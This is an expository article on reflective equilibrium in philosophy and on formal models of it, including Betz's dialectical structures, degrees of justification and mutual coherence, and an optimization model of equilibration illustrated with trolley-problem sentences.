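# Computational models of reflective equilibrium and coherence-based belief revision

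## Reflective equilibrium and why anyone would formalize it

Reflective equilibrium is a way of justifying general principles and particular judgments together by adjusting each to the other until they agree. Philosophers also use the term for the resulting state of agreement. The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the idea in 1955 in answer to a question about logic, and John Rawls named it in 1971 in a book about justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Since the 1990s, philosophers, logicians, psychologists and computer scientists have built computer models of reflective equilibrium and of the wider idea of revising beliefs for the sake of coherence.

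Writers on reflective equilibrium use different terms, including judgments, intuitions, convictions and inferences. Below, a *commitment* is any sentence that a person currently accepts, such as a judgment about a particular case, and a *theory* is a set of principles meant to systematize the person's commitments.

### From rules of inference to principles of justice

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference. Deriving it from another rule only raises the same question about that rule. He answered that rules and the particular inferences people draw justify one another. We change a rule when it licenses an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference when it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Goodman knew this reasoning was circular but thought the circle harmless, because agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification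 either needs.

The rule that whatever holds of one member of a group probably holds of the next works well for inferring that one piece of copper conducts electricity because another does. But the same rule implies that if one man in a room is a third son, the man beside him probably is too. Nobody accepts that conclusion, so the rule must change. A roulette player who expects black after a run of red may instead revise his judgment to fit a rule. He considers the rule that separate spins do not influence each other, finds that he cannot give it up, and drops his expectation.

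Rawls (1951) had already tried something similar for ethics. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, he compared the moral philosopher with the student of inductive logic, because both look for principles that capture the judgments reasonable people already make. He first settled whose judgments count. A "competent moral judge" has normal intelligence, knows the facts, keeps an open mind and can weigh other people's interests as if they were his own. Rawls avoided defining this judge by the principles the judge holds, because he wanted the judge's agreement to count later as a reason for the principles.

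Rawls's procedure uses a competent judge's verdict only if it is "considered", which means it must pass seven tests. The judge must have nothing to fear and nothing to gain from the verdict. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, and he must have looked into the facts and given every side a hearing. He must feel certain of the verdict, and other competent judges must decide similar cases the same way. He must also not have reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle, because judgments produced by a principle can't fairly test that principle.

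The philosopher then looks for an "explication" of these judgments, meaning a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them consistently to the same cases to the same verdicts. Rawls wanted as few principles as possible and remarked that a separate principle for each case would gain nothing. He also thought that when a good principle conflicts with some considered judgments, people who see the conflict can come to feel that the judgments were mistaken.

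The requirement that conflicts be actual excludes all hypothetical cases, including many that later moral philosophers have studied, such as the trolley problem (a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one). Rawls's 1971 conditions are looser. People's considered judgments are those they make when they are well informed, neither frightened nor upset, without a personal stake, and confident. By 1974 he admitted judgments at every level of generality, from single cases to abstract principles.

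The term "reflective equilibrium" comes from Rawls (1971), who asked in *A Theory of Justice* which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew what place they would have in it. To describe that choice fairly, he wrote, we work from both ends. We start from weak conditions that most people share, see what principles follow, and compare these with our convictions. Some convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, serve as "provisional fixed points". We are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth, and there the principles may give us guidance that we lacked. When the principles conflict with our convictions, we may revise either, and Rawls included the fixed points in this. He called the result an equilibrium because principles and judgments finally coincide, and reflective because we know which principles our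 judgments conform to and where those principles come from. He added that a new case or argument may upset it.

An example that begins in Rawls's 1951 paper shows how a person can adjust judgments and principles to each other. A teacher thinks less of a pupil for being timid. Someone reminds her of the rule that nobody deserves condemnation for a trait he would have had whatever he had chosen. She accepts the rule, reconsiders her judgment of the boy and withdraws it, as Rawls observed people often do. Suppose, going beyond Rawls's example, that she then adopts a broader rule, which excuses whatever such a trait leads a person to do. When a pupil with an inborn violent temper breaks another child's arm, the broader rule excuses him, but she finds that she cannot. So she narrows the rule to excuse the temper but let her blame him for the blow if he could have held back. Later she hears that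 the timid boy once watched a friend being bullied and did nothing, and she does not know what to think. Under the narrowed rule, the answer depends on whether he could have fetched help. She has now revised a judgment to fit a principle, revised a principle to fit a judgment, and begun to use a principle to settle a case on which she had no judgment.

The teacher's final position is coherent, which requires more than freedom from contradiction. Someone who believes that promises bind, that whales deserve protection and that plagiarism is wrong holds three consistent beliefs, but none of them supports the others. The legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg counts mutual support and comprehensiveness as parts of coherence alongside consistency, as Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) report in *Reflective equilibrium*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the method. The teacher's rule explains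 why excusing the timid boy and blaming the violent one fit together, and it also applies to pupils she has yet to meet.

Coherence of this sort can be too easy to achieve, however, because a person can always make her beliefs support one another by discarding the ones that do not fit. Catherine Elgin, who built a general theory of justification on reflective equilibrium, warned that mutual support may rest on "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". She therefore gives a person's initial commitments a defeasible presumption in their favour. Michael DePaul leaves room for something more like conversion, in which a reader of Marx or Nietzsche ends up with moral beliefs that have little connection with the old ones. Rawls's description does not settle how much a starting point should weigh against a better theory, which is perhaps the most consequential choice in the method.

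### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person's principles fit her commitments on the topic after she has smoothed out a few irregularities, without considering anything else. Rawls described this version without endorsing it. Norman Daniels made the contrast with a *wide* equilibrium central. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979), he argued that a two-tiered picture, in which principles generate judgments, makes it intractable to justify moral theories unless one gives the judgments privileged standing by calling them intuitions. He added a third tier of background theories, for example about what a person is or what role morality plays in a society, and asked for coherence among all three.

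The third tier, the background theories, helps only if it brings support of its own. Suppose that someone judges that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice to that effect. She then defends the principle with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through a genuine choice, and that nobody ever makes a genuine choice. If her only ground for denying free choice is her original judgment, she has counted one piece of evidence twice. Daniels's independence constraint forbids this by requiring that the background theories favour the principles on grounds that differ, at least in part, from the fit between the principles and the judgments. DePaul thought the constraint superfluous, because a person who contrived her background beliefs in this way would not be following the method. That answers the case of bad faith, but Daniels also worried about an honest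 person whose principles happen to fit the cases she has considered and would fail on others, much as an accidental regularity in nature differs from a law. DePaul's objection has less force here, although he replied that a large enough stock of cases would expose the accident.

Factual beliefs matter too, because a principle yields a verdict on a case only when combined with beliefs about what happened. Brun and colleagues describe an example that Manuel Cordes takes from British law. The double jeopardy principle barred courts from reopening decided cases. Once DNA testing could show that an earlier acquittal had been wrong, the principle conflicted with people's views about particular cases, and on Cordes's account the principle gave way. The conflict arose from newly available facts, without any prior change in people's views about justice.

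In its strongest form, wide equilibrium requires a person to consider every principle to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, along with all the relevant arguments for each. Rawls doubted that anyone can reach that state, so he settled for comparing his own principles with a few familiar rivals.

### States, processes and the purpose of a model

"Reflective equilibrium" has so far meant two things, and formal work has to distinguish them. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, separate a static idea, that justification consists in agreement between commitments and a systematic theory, from a dynamic one, that people can reach such agreement by adjusting the two to each other. The static idea describes an *equilibrium state*, and the dynamic idea describes *equilibration*, the process that may or may not lead to that state.

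Defining reflective equilibrium as a state does not specify how a person must reach it. A child who has memorized a doctrine might satisfy the definition without ever having revised anything, while someone can revise conscientiously for years and still hold beliefs that don't fit together. Those who think the process provides the justification, as T. M. Scanlon does, will judge these two people differently from those who look only at the end state. The process also raises questions that the state does not, such as whether the order in which a person considers cases affects where she ends up, a possibility Rawls allowed.

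A model of the process can be *normative*, specifying how a person should revise her commitments, or *descriptive*, specifying how people in fact revise them. If experiments show that people adjust their commitments in some other way, a descriptive model has failed. A normative model may survive the same experiments, because people may be reasoning badly, but it is open to serious objection if it allows revisions that nobody could defend on reflection. Rawls was not entirely consistent on this point. In 1951 he insisted that an explication is not a theory of what causes people's judgments, and that the causes are irrelevant to his question. In 1974 he called reflective equilibrium, "if you wish, a kind of psychology". Perhaps he meant only that the method describes a person's moral outlook without presupposing moral truths, but the two remarks still suggest different kinds of model. Most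 formal models of reflective equilibrium follow the first remark, whereas much of the psychological work on coherence is descriptive.

Beisbart and Brun avoid the word "method" because a model can be normative without being a procedure to follow. In their view, a description of equilibration may work as a reconstruction that shows how a person could have reached a justified position by a series of adjustments, whatever path her thinking actually took.

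### The complaint and the proposed remedy

Rawls told his readers that he would not work through the process he had described. He only assumed that it would come to rest, writing that by going back and forth "I assume that eventually we shall find" a fitting description of the choice of principles. He described the process as two things moving towards each other. The teacher cannot tell from this which of her two boys' cases should change the rule and which should be decided by it, or when she may stop.

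Critics have interpreted the method in incompatible ways. Richard Brandt complained that it seemed only to reshuffle a person's initial prejudices, which would make it too conservative. Others feared that it permits nearly anything, since different people, or one person at different times, might reach conflicting equilibria. Joseph Raz and Peter Singer found it close to empty, because if every argument and criticism can enter the deliberation, the advice comes down to thinking things over and adopting the best view. Scanlon conceded most of this last charge, but replied that the method still rules out treating any class of judgments as settled in advance or excluding any considered judgments from the inquiry. This is correct, but it does not specify how to decide which judgments to keep when they conflict.

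None of these disputes could end without a fixed version of the method. Beisbart and Brun observe that some objections defeat one version but not another, so a defender can switch versions when the objection changes. Brun and colleagues blame vague descriptions of the method for the inconclusive debate and give this as a reason for formal work. A group of formal modellers write on their project page, *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, that the method was "underspecified".

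A formal model replaces the informal picture of reflective equilibrium with a small artificial world, typically a limited stock of sentences, a fixed set of logical connections among them, and an agent that follows an explicit rule of adjustment. The modeller must decide what counts as fit, how much weight to give simplicity, and when the agent stops, and readers can see and dispute each decision. A computer can then start the agent from thousands of different sets of commitments and record where it ends. If two runs from the same starting point end in different places, this version of the method does not always lead one person to one outcome. A good outcome shows only that the procedure can work, and many good outcomes show only that it often works on the cases the modeller chose.

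The models are limited by their simplifications. Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter, whose model Brun and colleagues summarize, represent a principle as a point in a space. The agent accepts any example near enough to the point and may shift the point when an example does not fit. Such agents can help answer structural questions, such as whether groups agree more readily when their members tell each other how they have classified examples. But they cannot invent a new kind of principle partway through, which is often how inquiry in ethics advances, and the model cannot establish whether a principle is true. When a simulated agent ends with absurd commitments, a critic will blame the method and a defender the model, and the simulation alone does not show which is right. Varying the assumptions helps. The group behind the project page ran four variants of its model over a broad spectrum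 of settings, which at least separates results that depend on one arbitrary choice from results that do not.

The models fall into four main families. *Optimization* models score each combination of commitments and theory, and the agent moves step by step towards a higher score. *Constraint satisfaction* models treat statements as nodes in a network, with links that favour either accepting two statements together or accepting one and rejecting the other. They look for the division into accepted and rejected statements that satisfies the greatest total weight of links. The logic of *belief revision* studies how to give up or adopt a belief with as little other change as possible. *Probabilistic* models replace plain acceptance with degrees of belief. In Finnur Dellsén's version, as Brun and colleagues describe it, a person is in equilibrium if her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability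 and everything she accepts follows from the comprehensive theory that they confirm most strongly. A comprehensive theory is one that answers every question salient in the context. Dellsén defines only the equilibrium state, and how someone with incoherent beliefs might reach it remains to be worked out.

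## Topics as networks of sentences and arguments

In a 2010 book in German, the philosopher Gregor Betz developed the theory of dialectical structures, a general way to represent a topic in a formal model. A *dialectical structure* is a set of sentences together with valid arguments that connect them. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) bases its optimization model on this theory, and *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents* (Kopecky 2022) bases its simulated debates on it.

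### Sentences, arguments and positions

The *sentence pool* is a fixed, finite set containing the sentences relevant to the topic and their negations. An *argument* consists of premises and a conclusion, all from the pool. In an example from Beisbart and colleagues, the premises are that it is wrong to sacrifice the single person in some trolley cases, and that nobody can save both that person and the group in any trolley case. The conclusion is that people are not always obliged to save as many lives as possible. The modeller supplies the arguments and vouches for their validity, which may rest on the form of the sentences, the meaning of their words or something else.

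A *position* is any set of sentences from the pool. It is *complete* if, for every sentence in the pool, it contains that sentence or its negation, and *minimally consistent* if it never contains both. A complete position is *dialectically consistent* if it is minimally consistent and contains the conclusion of every argument whose premises it contains. An incomplete position is dialectically consistent if it can be extended to a complete, dialectically consistent position.

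Checking an incomplete position against one argument at a time can miss an inconsistency. *Justifying Inference to the Best Explanation as a Practical Meta-Syllogism* (Betz 2011) gives an example. Suppose that *p* and *t* together imply *r*, while *p* and not-*t* together imply *q*. Someone accepts *p*, rejects both *q* and *r*, and has no view on *t*. She violates neither argument, because she hasn't accepted all the premises of either. But if she accepts *t* she must accept *r*, and if she rejects *t* she must accept *q*. She rejects both *q* and *r*, so her position is inconsistent.

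The *closure* of a consistent position is the set of sentences common to all the complete consistent positions that extend it. It contains the position itself and everything the position implies.

### Four sentences about trolleys

Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed several trolley cases in a well-known article of 2008, which Tanja Rechnitzer later reconstructed as a list of sentences and arguments. Four of the sentences make an example small enough to work through by hand:

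- s1: A judge must not have an innocent person executed on a false charge, even to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- s2: A bystander at a switch may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman and not five.
- s3: A bystander on a bridge must not push a large man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- s4: A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

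The principle s4 implies s1, the negation of s2, and s3. These arguments rely on unstated facts, for instance that the false charge would kill the innocent person. Beisbart and colleagues let modellers include arguments that are valid only given certain background theories, so a model that contains only commitments and principles can still represent a wide equilibrium.

Four sentences allow 2⁴ = 16 complete positions, nine of which are consistent. Anyone who accepts s4 must also accept s1 and s3 and reject s2, so only one consistent position contains s4. Anyone who rejects s4 may judge the three cases in any way, which gives the other eight.

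Suppose a person accepts s1, s2 and s3, as many people do, and has no view on s4. Her position is consistent, and its closure adds the negation of s4. The closure of s4 alone is s1, not-s2, s3 and s4. If she comes to like s4 as a principle, she can accept it only by giving up s2, her judgment about the switch. Consistency rules out keeping both but doesn't determine which one she should keep.

### Counting positions

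Betz (2009), in *On degrees of justification*, turned the count of consistent positions into a measure of how well a debate supports a claim. The *degree of justification* of position A given position B is

DOJ(A | B) = (number of complete consistent positions that extend both A and B) / (number of complete consistent positions that extend B).

If B is empty, the result is the unconditional degree of justification of A. Betz took the basic idea from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. He also calls the measure the degree of partial entailment, because it equals 1 when B implies A and 0 when B rules A out. In the trolley example, the degree of justification of s4 depends on what a person has already accepted, as follows.

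| Already accepted | Consistent complete positions left | Of these, with s4 | Degree of justification of s4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 9 | 1 | 1/9 |
| s1 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| s1 and s3 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| s1, not-s2 and s3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| s2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each judgment that agrees with s4 raises s4's degree, although none of them entails it. Deductive arguments alone can thus provide support that falls short of proof. Even accepting all three consequences of s4 takes a person only halfway to accepting the principle, because she can hold those judgments and still reject it.

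Betz showed that arguments for a thesis raise its degree of justification and arguments against it lower it. If a new sentence that implies s4 is added to the pool, there are ten consistent positions, two of which contain s4, so the degree of justification of s4 rises from 1/9 to 1/5. If the new sentence implies the negation of s4 instead, there are seventeen consistent positions, only one of which contains s4, so its degree falls to 1/17.

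According to Betz, a high degree of justification is desirable because it makes a position *robust*. Many ways of settling the remaining questions are compatible with such a position, so new commitments or discoveries are less likely to make it inconsistent. But a person can also make her position robust by saying little, since the empty position has degree 1 and dropping a sentence never lowers the degree. A principle that implies a lot, as a good moral principle should, therefore starts at a disadvantage, which is why s4 begins at 1/9.

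Betz's work on inference to the best explanation partly meets this difficulty, because there he compares rival hypotheses on the assumption that a person should accept one of them. In one constructed case, a hypothesis explains two facts using only agreed background knowledge, while its rival explains one of them through a chain of disputable assumptions. The better explanation has the lower outright degree, 0.19 against 0.48, but the higher degree given the facts, 0.44 against 0.33. Betz attributes its low outright degree partly to the small size of the debate, in which almost every argument is a prediction that might fail. He expects independent arguments for and against the hypotheses to dominate in a fuller debate. This seems plausible, but it makes an outright degree hard to interpret in any example small enough to inspect.

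The measure also gives every complete consistent position equal weight, as if each were equally likely to be right. Betz's earlier paper, *Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods* (2008), instead treated arguments as constraints on a person's subjective degrees of belief, so people with different starting beliefs could evaluate the same debate differently. Counting positions removes that subjectivity, but the result then depends on which sentences the modeller has put in the pool.

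### Inferential density and mutual coherence

Counting also shows how much a whole set of arguments restricts what people can believe. With *n* sentences, counting a sentence and its negation once, and *m* complete consistent positions, the *inferential density* of the structure is

D = (n − log₂ m) / n.

The density is 0 if the arguments exclude no positions and 1 if they leave only one. *Inferential density*, a page in the documentation of the debate-analysis software taupy, gives the example of one argument from two premises to a conclusion. This argument excludes one of the eight complete positions, the one that accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, so the density is about 0.06. The trolley example has a density of about 0.21.

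Adding an argument doesn't always raise the density. An argument from s2 to the negation of s4 would change nothing, because it is the contrapositive of one already present. If someone found a valid argument from s1 and s3 to s4, it would exclude two more positions, raise the density to about 0.30, and immediately make the person who accepts s1, s2 and s3 inconsistent. It is unsettled whether results from one structure carry over to denser ones. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a study of the optimization model, lists inferential density as a topic for further work.

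*Mutual coherence* measures how well two positions fit each other. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that matches voters with candidates, awards points when both give the same answer to a statement and deducts them when the answers differ. Betz, Chekan and Mchedlidze (2023), in *Heuristic Algorithms for the Approximation of Mutual Coherence*, point out that this rule ignores the inferential relations between statements. A voter who wants animals to have a right to life and a candidate who opposes eating animal products may agree closely even if they have answered none of the same questions.

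Tomoji Shogenji's measure of 1999 divides the probability that two opinions are both true by the product of their separate probabilities. It requires someone to supply the probabilities, and it drops to zero as soon as the opinions contradict each other on one point, however well the rest fits. Betz's measure avoids both problems by counting positions and by comparing the opinions piece by piece. For a set of sentences X and a position Y, the *confirmation* value is

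Conf(X, Y) = [DOJ(Y | X) − DOJ(Y | not X)] / [DOJ(Y | X) + DOJ(Y | not X)],

where "not X" covers the complete consistent positions that don't extend X. The value is fixed at 1 if Y implies X and at −1 if Y contradicts X. To find the mutual coherence of A and B, take the average of Conf(X, B) over all non-empty subsets X of A, then the average of Conf(X, A) over all non-empty subsets X of B, and average the two results.

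Suppose one person accepts only s1 and s3 and another accepts only the principle s4. The principle implies all three non-empty subsets of the first person's view, so the average in that direction is 1. In the other direction, s1 and s3 hold together in the one consistent position with s4 and in two of the eight without it, so the value is (1 − 1/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 0.6. Their mutual coherence is 0.8. If the first person also accepts s2, four of her seven non-empty subsets contain s2 and score −1, and the other three score 1, so the average is −1/7. Her whole view now contradicts s4, so the value in the other direction is −1. Mutual coherence falls to −4/7, about −0.57, so adding one judgment about a switch turns close agreement into marked conflict.

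### When there are too many positions to count

Each new sentence doubles the number of complete positions, so a pool of 200 sentences has more than 10⁶⁰, too many for any computer to list. Programs called model counters count positions in groups instead, but computer scientists conjecture that no efficient general method exists for the underlying problem, #SAT. Mutual coherence requires even more counting, because an opinion of ten sentences has 1,023 non-empty subsets and each needs its own counts.

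Betz and colleagues looked for ways to run the counter less often. Many confirmation values can be found without it. If B denies a sentence of A, every subset of A that contains this sentence scores −1. One such denial determines the scores of about half of A's subsets, two determine about three quarters and three about seven eighths. Subsets contained in B score 1. The quickest heuristic assumes that the remaining subsets score 0, so it never runs the counter. A slower one computes exact values for a random sample of the remaining subsets and uses the sample average for the rest.

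Since most published maps of debates have no more than 25 statements, the researchers generated larger artificial ones. They began with a few key statements and attached arguments for and against them, rejecting any argument that left no consistent position. On 63 such maps, with 50 to 200 statements, they compared 1,627 pairs of opinions. On a measure that runs from −1 to 1, the sampling heuristic's average squared error was 0.0035 when it drew half as many subsets as the opinion had sentences, and 0.0007 when it drew three times as many.

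These errors are small, but the test could include only cases where the exact answer was computable. Opinions on the 200-statement maps had only five sentences, so 15 samples cover nearly half of the 31 subsets. Sampling saves more computation on longer opinions, for which the error grew slowly. Each sample still requires the model counter, so sampling does not help when even a single count is infeasible.

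The quickest heuristic ignores the arguments and compares only the sentences on which both opinions take a side. For the person who accepts s1 and s3 and the one who accepts s4, it returns 0, but the exact value is 0.8. Betz and colleagues also tried a version that checks what each opinion implies. They recommend the simpler version because the two differed in fewer than 1% of their pairs. However, their random opinions seldom implied anything about each other, whereas people who argue about a topic tend to choose sentences that do.

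### What a dialectical structure leaves out

In a dialectical structure, s1 and s4 are only labels, which don't show that s4 is a general principle and s1 a verdict on one case. They are connected only because the modeller entered an argument. Any sentence can therefore serve as a principle, and a convoluted one counts the same as a simple one. Beisbart and colleagues reply that the modeller can keep convoluted principles and artificial predicates out of the pool. This works, but then the modeller makes part of the judgment about what makes a theory simple before the calculation starts. The modeller must also keep out conjunctions of principles, since otherwise someone could combine any theory into one long sentence and count it as a single principle.

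The missing structure also affects probabilities. taupy's *Degrees of justification* treats these degrees as probabilities, as Betz does, but Betz adds a condition. If the pool contains "A", "B" and "A or B", the degrees obey the laws of probability only if the modeller has also entered the arguments from "A" to "A or B" and from "B" to "A or B". Without these arguments, a complete position may accept "A", reject "A or B" and still count as consistent.

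Inductive support is harder to accommodate. For example, one might argue that most professors have been abroad and Peter is a professor, so Peter has probably been abroad. A reasonable person who knows that Peter hates travelling can accept both premises and still deny the conclusion. If a modeller entered this as an ordinary argument, that person's position would count as inconsistent. Beisbart and colleagues suggest admitting inductive arguments and reading "consistent" as a looser kind of coherence, but they leave the details to future work. The degrees in the trolley table capture the support that a principle gains from its consequences, but not the support that a statistical generalization lends to a single case.

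Finally, all the arguments are present from the start. In a paper on how groups combine their beliefs, Kopecky and Betz assume that everyone in the group accepts the arguments as valid and that nobody should raise further ones for the time being. Real discussions of trolley cases seldom meet this condition. Suppose someone proposes s5, the principle that nobody may kill one person as a means of saving others. It implies s1 and s3 but does not forbid the bystander to divert the trolley, so the person who began with s1, s2 and s3 could adopt it and keep all her judgments. Although neither s4 nor s5 implies the other, adding s5 to the pool also raises the degree of justification of s4 from 1/9 to 1/6, because it makes positions that accept s1 and s3 more common.

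## Equilibrium as an optimization problem

A person who accepts s1, s2 and s3 and then comes to like the principle s4 must give up either the principle or her judgment about the switch. Beisbart and colleagues resolve such conflicts by scoring every combination of commitments and theory. A simulated agent alternately revises its commitments and its theory until no revision raises the score. They note that earlier formal work concentrated on defining coherence and did not separate commitments from theories, so it could not model the two adjusting to each other.

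### Three measures and one score

The agent's *epistemic state* is a pair (C, T), where C is the set of her commitments and T is her theory. Both are positions in a fixed dialectical structure. The theory must be dialectically consistent, but the commitments need only be minimally consistent. The agent may therefore accept both s2 and s4 for a while, as someone might before noticing that they conflict. The same sentence can be both a principle and a commitment.

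*Account* measures how closely the commitments match cl(T), the closure of the theory. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to the distance between them. Each sentence that the theory implies but on which the agent has no view adds 0.3. If the pool has *n* sentences, counting a sentence and its negation once, and the total distance is d(C, T), then

A(C, T) = 1 − (d(C, T) / n)².

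The penalty of 0.3 gives the agent a reason to accept what her theory implies, which fits Goodman's idea that rules and judgments should agree. Beisbart and colleagues argue for a penalty of this kind but not for the specific value of 0.3.

*Systematicity* depends only on the theory. It falls with the number of principles, |T|, and rises with the number of sentences they imply, |cl(T)|, which includes the principles themselves:

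S(T) = 1 − ((|T| − 1) / |cl(T)|)².

The empty theory has systematicity 0.

*Faithfulness* compares the current commitments with the initial ones, C₀. Each initial commitment that the agent has dropped or reversed adds 1 to a distance d₀(C₀, C), while new commitments add nothing:

F(C | C₀) = 1 − (d₀(C₀, C) / n)².

There are two reasons to include this measure. Initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, as Elgin holds. They also fix the topic, so an agent who abandons most of them may have changed the subject.

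Because of the squares, small departures lower the score only slightly, while large ones lower it a lot. In a pool of four sentences, the first complete mismatch lowers account by 1/16, the second by a further 3/16, and the fourth by a further 7/16.

The *achievement function* is the weighted sum

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀),

where the three weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Only account depends on both the commitments and the theory. If its weight were 0, the agent would adopt the most systematic theory she could find and keep her initial commitments, whether or not the two had anything to do with each other.

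A *global optimum* is a state that no other state outscores, given the same initial commitments. A finite pool always has at least one. Since even the best available state may fit together badly, Beisbart and colleagues take four further requirements from the informal literature, here in order of increasing strength:

- The commitments are dialectically consistent.
- The commitments and the theory are consistent with each other.
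- The theory implies every commitment.
- The theory implies every commitment and nothing else.

If the agent's theory is s4 and she accepts only s1 and s3, the theory implies both her commitments. But it also implies that the bystander may not divert the trolley, on which she has no view, so her state fails the strongest requirement. Beisbart and colleagues call a global optimum an *equilibrium state* if its commitments and theory are consistent, and a *full equilibrium state* if it meets the strongest requirement.

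### Scoring the trolley judgments

Suppose the agent starts with commitments s1, s2 and s3, and the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. In each of the following states, the commitments are exactly what the theory implies, so account is 1.

| Theory | Commitments | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s4 | s1, not-s2, s3, s4 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 |
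| s2 | s2, not-s4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| s1, s2 | s1, s2, not-s4 | 0.889 | 0.9375 | 0.955 |
| s1, s2, s3 | s1, s2, s3, not-s4 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |

The state built on s4 is the only global optimum, and it is a full equilibrium state. In this state, the agent has given up s2, her judgment that the bystander may divert the trolley. This one mismatch in a pool of four sentences lowers faithfulness by 1/16 and the score by about 0.006. Keeping all three judgments as separate principles lowers systematicity by a quarter and the score by 0.0875.

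She could also have dropped s2 without accepting its negation. Dropping a judgment reduces faithfulness as much as reversing it does, but having no view on something the theory implies also lowers account, so this state scores only 0.991. Once she has adopted s4, suspending judgment about the switch is therefore no better than reversing her judgment.

The theory with three principles merely repeats her judgments. Freivogel (2023) points out in *Virtuously Circular* that anyone can achieve a perfect fit this way, so fit alone is a poor test of a theory. He calls a principle *ad hoc* if its only purpose is to account for itself. In the three-principle theory, s1 and s3 are ad hoc, but s2 is not, because it also implies not-s4. Adding an ad hoc principle always lowers systematicity. If the original theory has *k* principles and implies *m* sentences, the fraction in the formula rises from (k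 − 1)/m to k/(m + 1), because *m* is never smaller than *k*.

The formula works less well for theories with only one principle, because their systematicity is always 1, however little they imply. The principle s4 implies three other sentences and s2 implies one, yet they count as equally systematic. As a result, an agent who keeps her judgment about the switch and forgets the other two outscores an agent who keeps all three, by 0.975 to 0.913. This ranking is hard to defend as an assessment of their moral views. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* also describes shortcomings of this systematicity measure and compares several replacements.

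### Revising by turns

Comparing all possible states identifies the best one, but it doesn't show how a person could get there. In the model, the agent starts with her initial commitments and an arbitrary theory, and then repeats two steps:

1. *Revise the theory.* She holds her commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the highest score from all dialectically consistent positions.
2. *Revise the commitments.* She holds her theory fixed and chooses the commitments with the highest score from all minimally consistent positions.

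If several candidates tie for the highest score, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. She stops when she reaches a *fixed point*, a state that neither step changes. Faithfulness is always measured against her initial commitments, so a series of small revisions counts as much as one large revision that ends in the same place.

In the trolley example, the agent first looks for a theory that suits her judgments s1, s2 and s3. The principle s4 contradicts s2, and she has no view on s4 itself, so the distance is 1.3, account is 0.894 and the score is 0.942. The theory that repeats her three judgments fits almost perfectly but scores only 0.909, so she adopts s4. Next she reconsiders her commitments with s4 fixed. Accepting s4 and keeping all three judgments would score 0.966, but accepting s4 and reversing s2 scores 0.994, so she reverses s2. Another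 round changes nothing.

The score can never fall during this process, because whenever the agent revises her theory or her commitments, her current ones are among the candidates. The tie rule ensures that she changes something only if the score strictly rises, so she can never return to a state she has left. The number of states is finite. For the four trolley sentences, there are 81 possible sets of commitments and 62 possible theories, which makes 5,022 pairs. The process must therefore end at a fixed point. Without the tie rule, the agent might switch forever between two equally good theories.

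Beisbart and colleagues describe the rising score as epistemic progress. The achievement function defines this progress, so the proof supports trusting the result only as far as there is reason to trust the function's three measures and their weights.

They also prove that every full equilibrium state is the outcome of some process. An agent who starts with the commitments of such a state can choose the state's theory at her first revision, and she then has no reason to change anything. The result does not cover agents who start with other commitments.

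If two sets of weights give the same global optima for the same structure and initial commitments, then so does every set of weights between them. The score under intermediate weights is a weighted average of the two original scores, and a state that is best on both is also best on their average. A modeller who finds the same global optima at the corners of a region of weights can therefore infer that they don't depend on the choice of weights within that region.

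### Two rival principles

Beisbart and colleagues' own examples use an abstract topic with seven sentences, here called r1 to r7 to distinguish them from the trolley sentences. Sentence r1 implies r3, r4, r5 and not-r6, and r2 implies r5, r6, r7 and not-r4. No one can consistently accept both r1 and r2, so they are rival principles that agree only about r5. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The four cases differ only in their initial commitments.

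| Case | Initial commitments | Theory at the global optimum | Initial commitments given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | r3, r4, r5 | r1 | none |
| B | r2, r3, r4, r5 | r1 | r2 |
| C | r3, r4, r5, r6, r7 | r1 or r2 | r6 and r7 (with r1), or r3 and r4 (with r2) |
| D | r3, r4, r5, not-r6, r7 | r1 | r7 |

All these optima are full equilibrium states, and the process reached one of them in each case. In case A, r1 implies everything the agent already believes, and she adds r1, not-r2 and not-r6 to her commitments. In case B, her initial commitments are inconsistent because r2 implies not-r4. She could restore consistency by giving up either r2 or r4. She gives up r2 because r1 accounts for r4 together with r3 and r5, while r2 accounts for only one of her other commitments. In case D, her initial commitments include not-r6, which contradicts r2, so r1 is again the better principle.

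Case C is the hardest because its initial commitments are consistent but support the two principles equally. The following table shows one run, with each state's score calculated from the formulas.

| Step | Revised | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | theory | r2, r3 | 0.970 |
| 2 | commitments | not-r1, r2, r3, not-r4, r5, r6, r7 | 0.987 |
| 3 | theory | r2 | 0.991 |
| 4 | commitments | not-r1, r2, not-r4, r5, r6, r7 | 0.992 |
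| 5 | theory | no change | 0.992 |
| 6 | commitments | no change | 0.992 |

At step 1, the theory consisting of r1 and r7 ties with the theory consisting of r2 and r3, and the agent picks the second at random. She then reverses her commitment on r4 to bring her commitments into line with the theory. Although they now match it completely, at step 3 she drops r3 from the theory, where it accounted only for itself.

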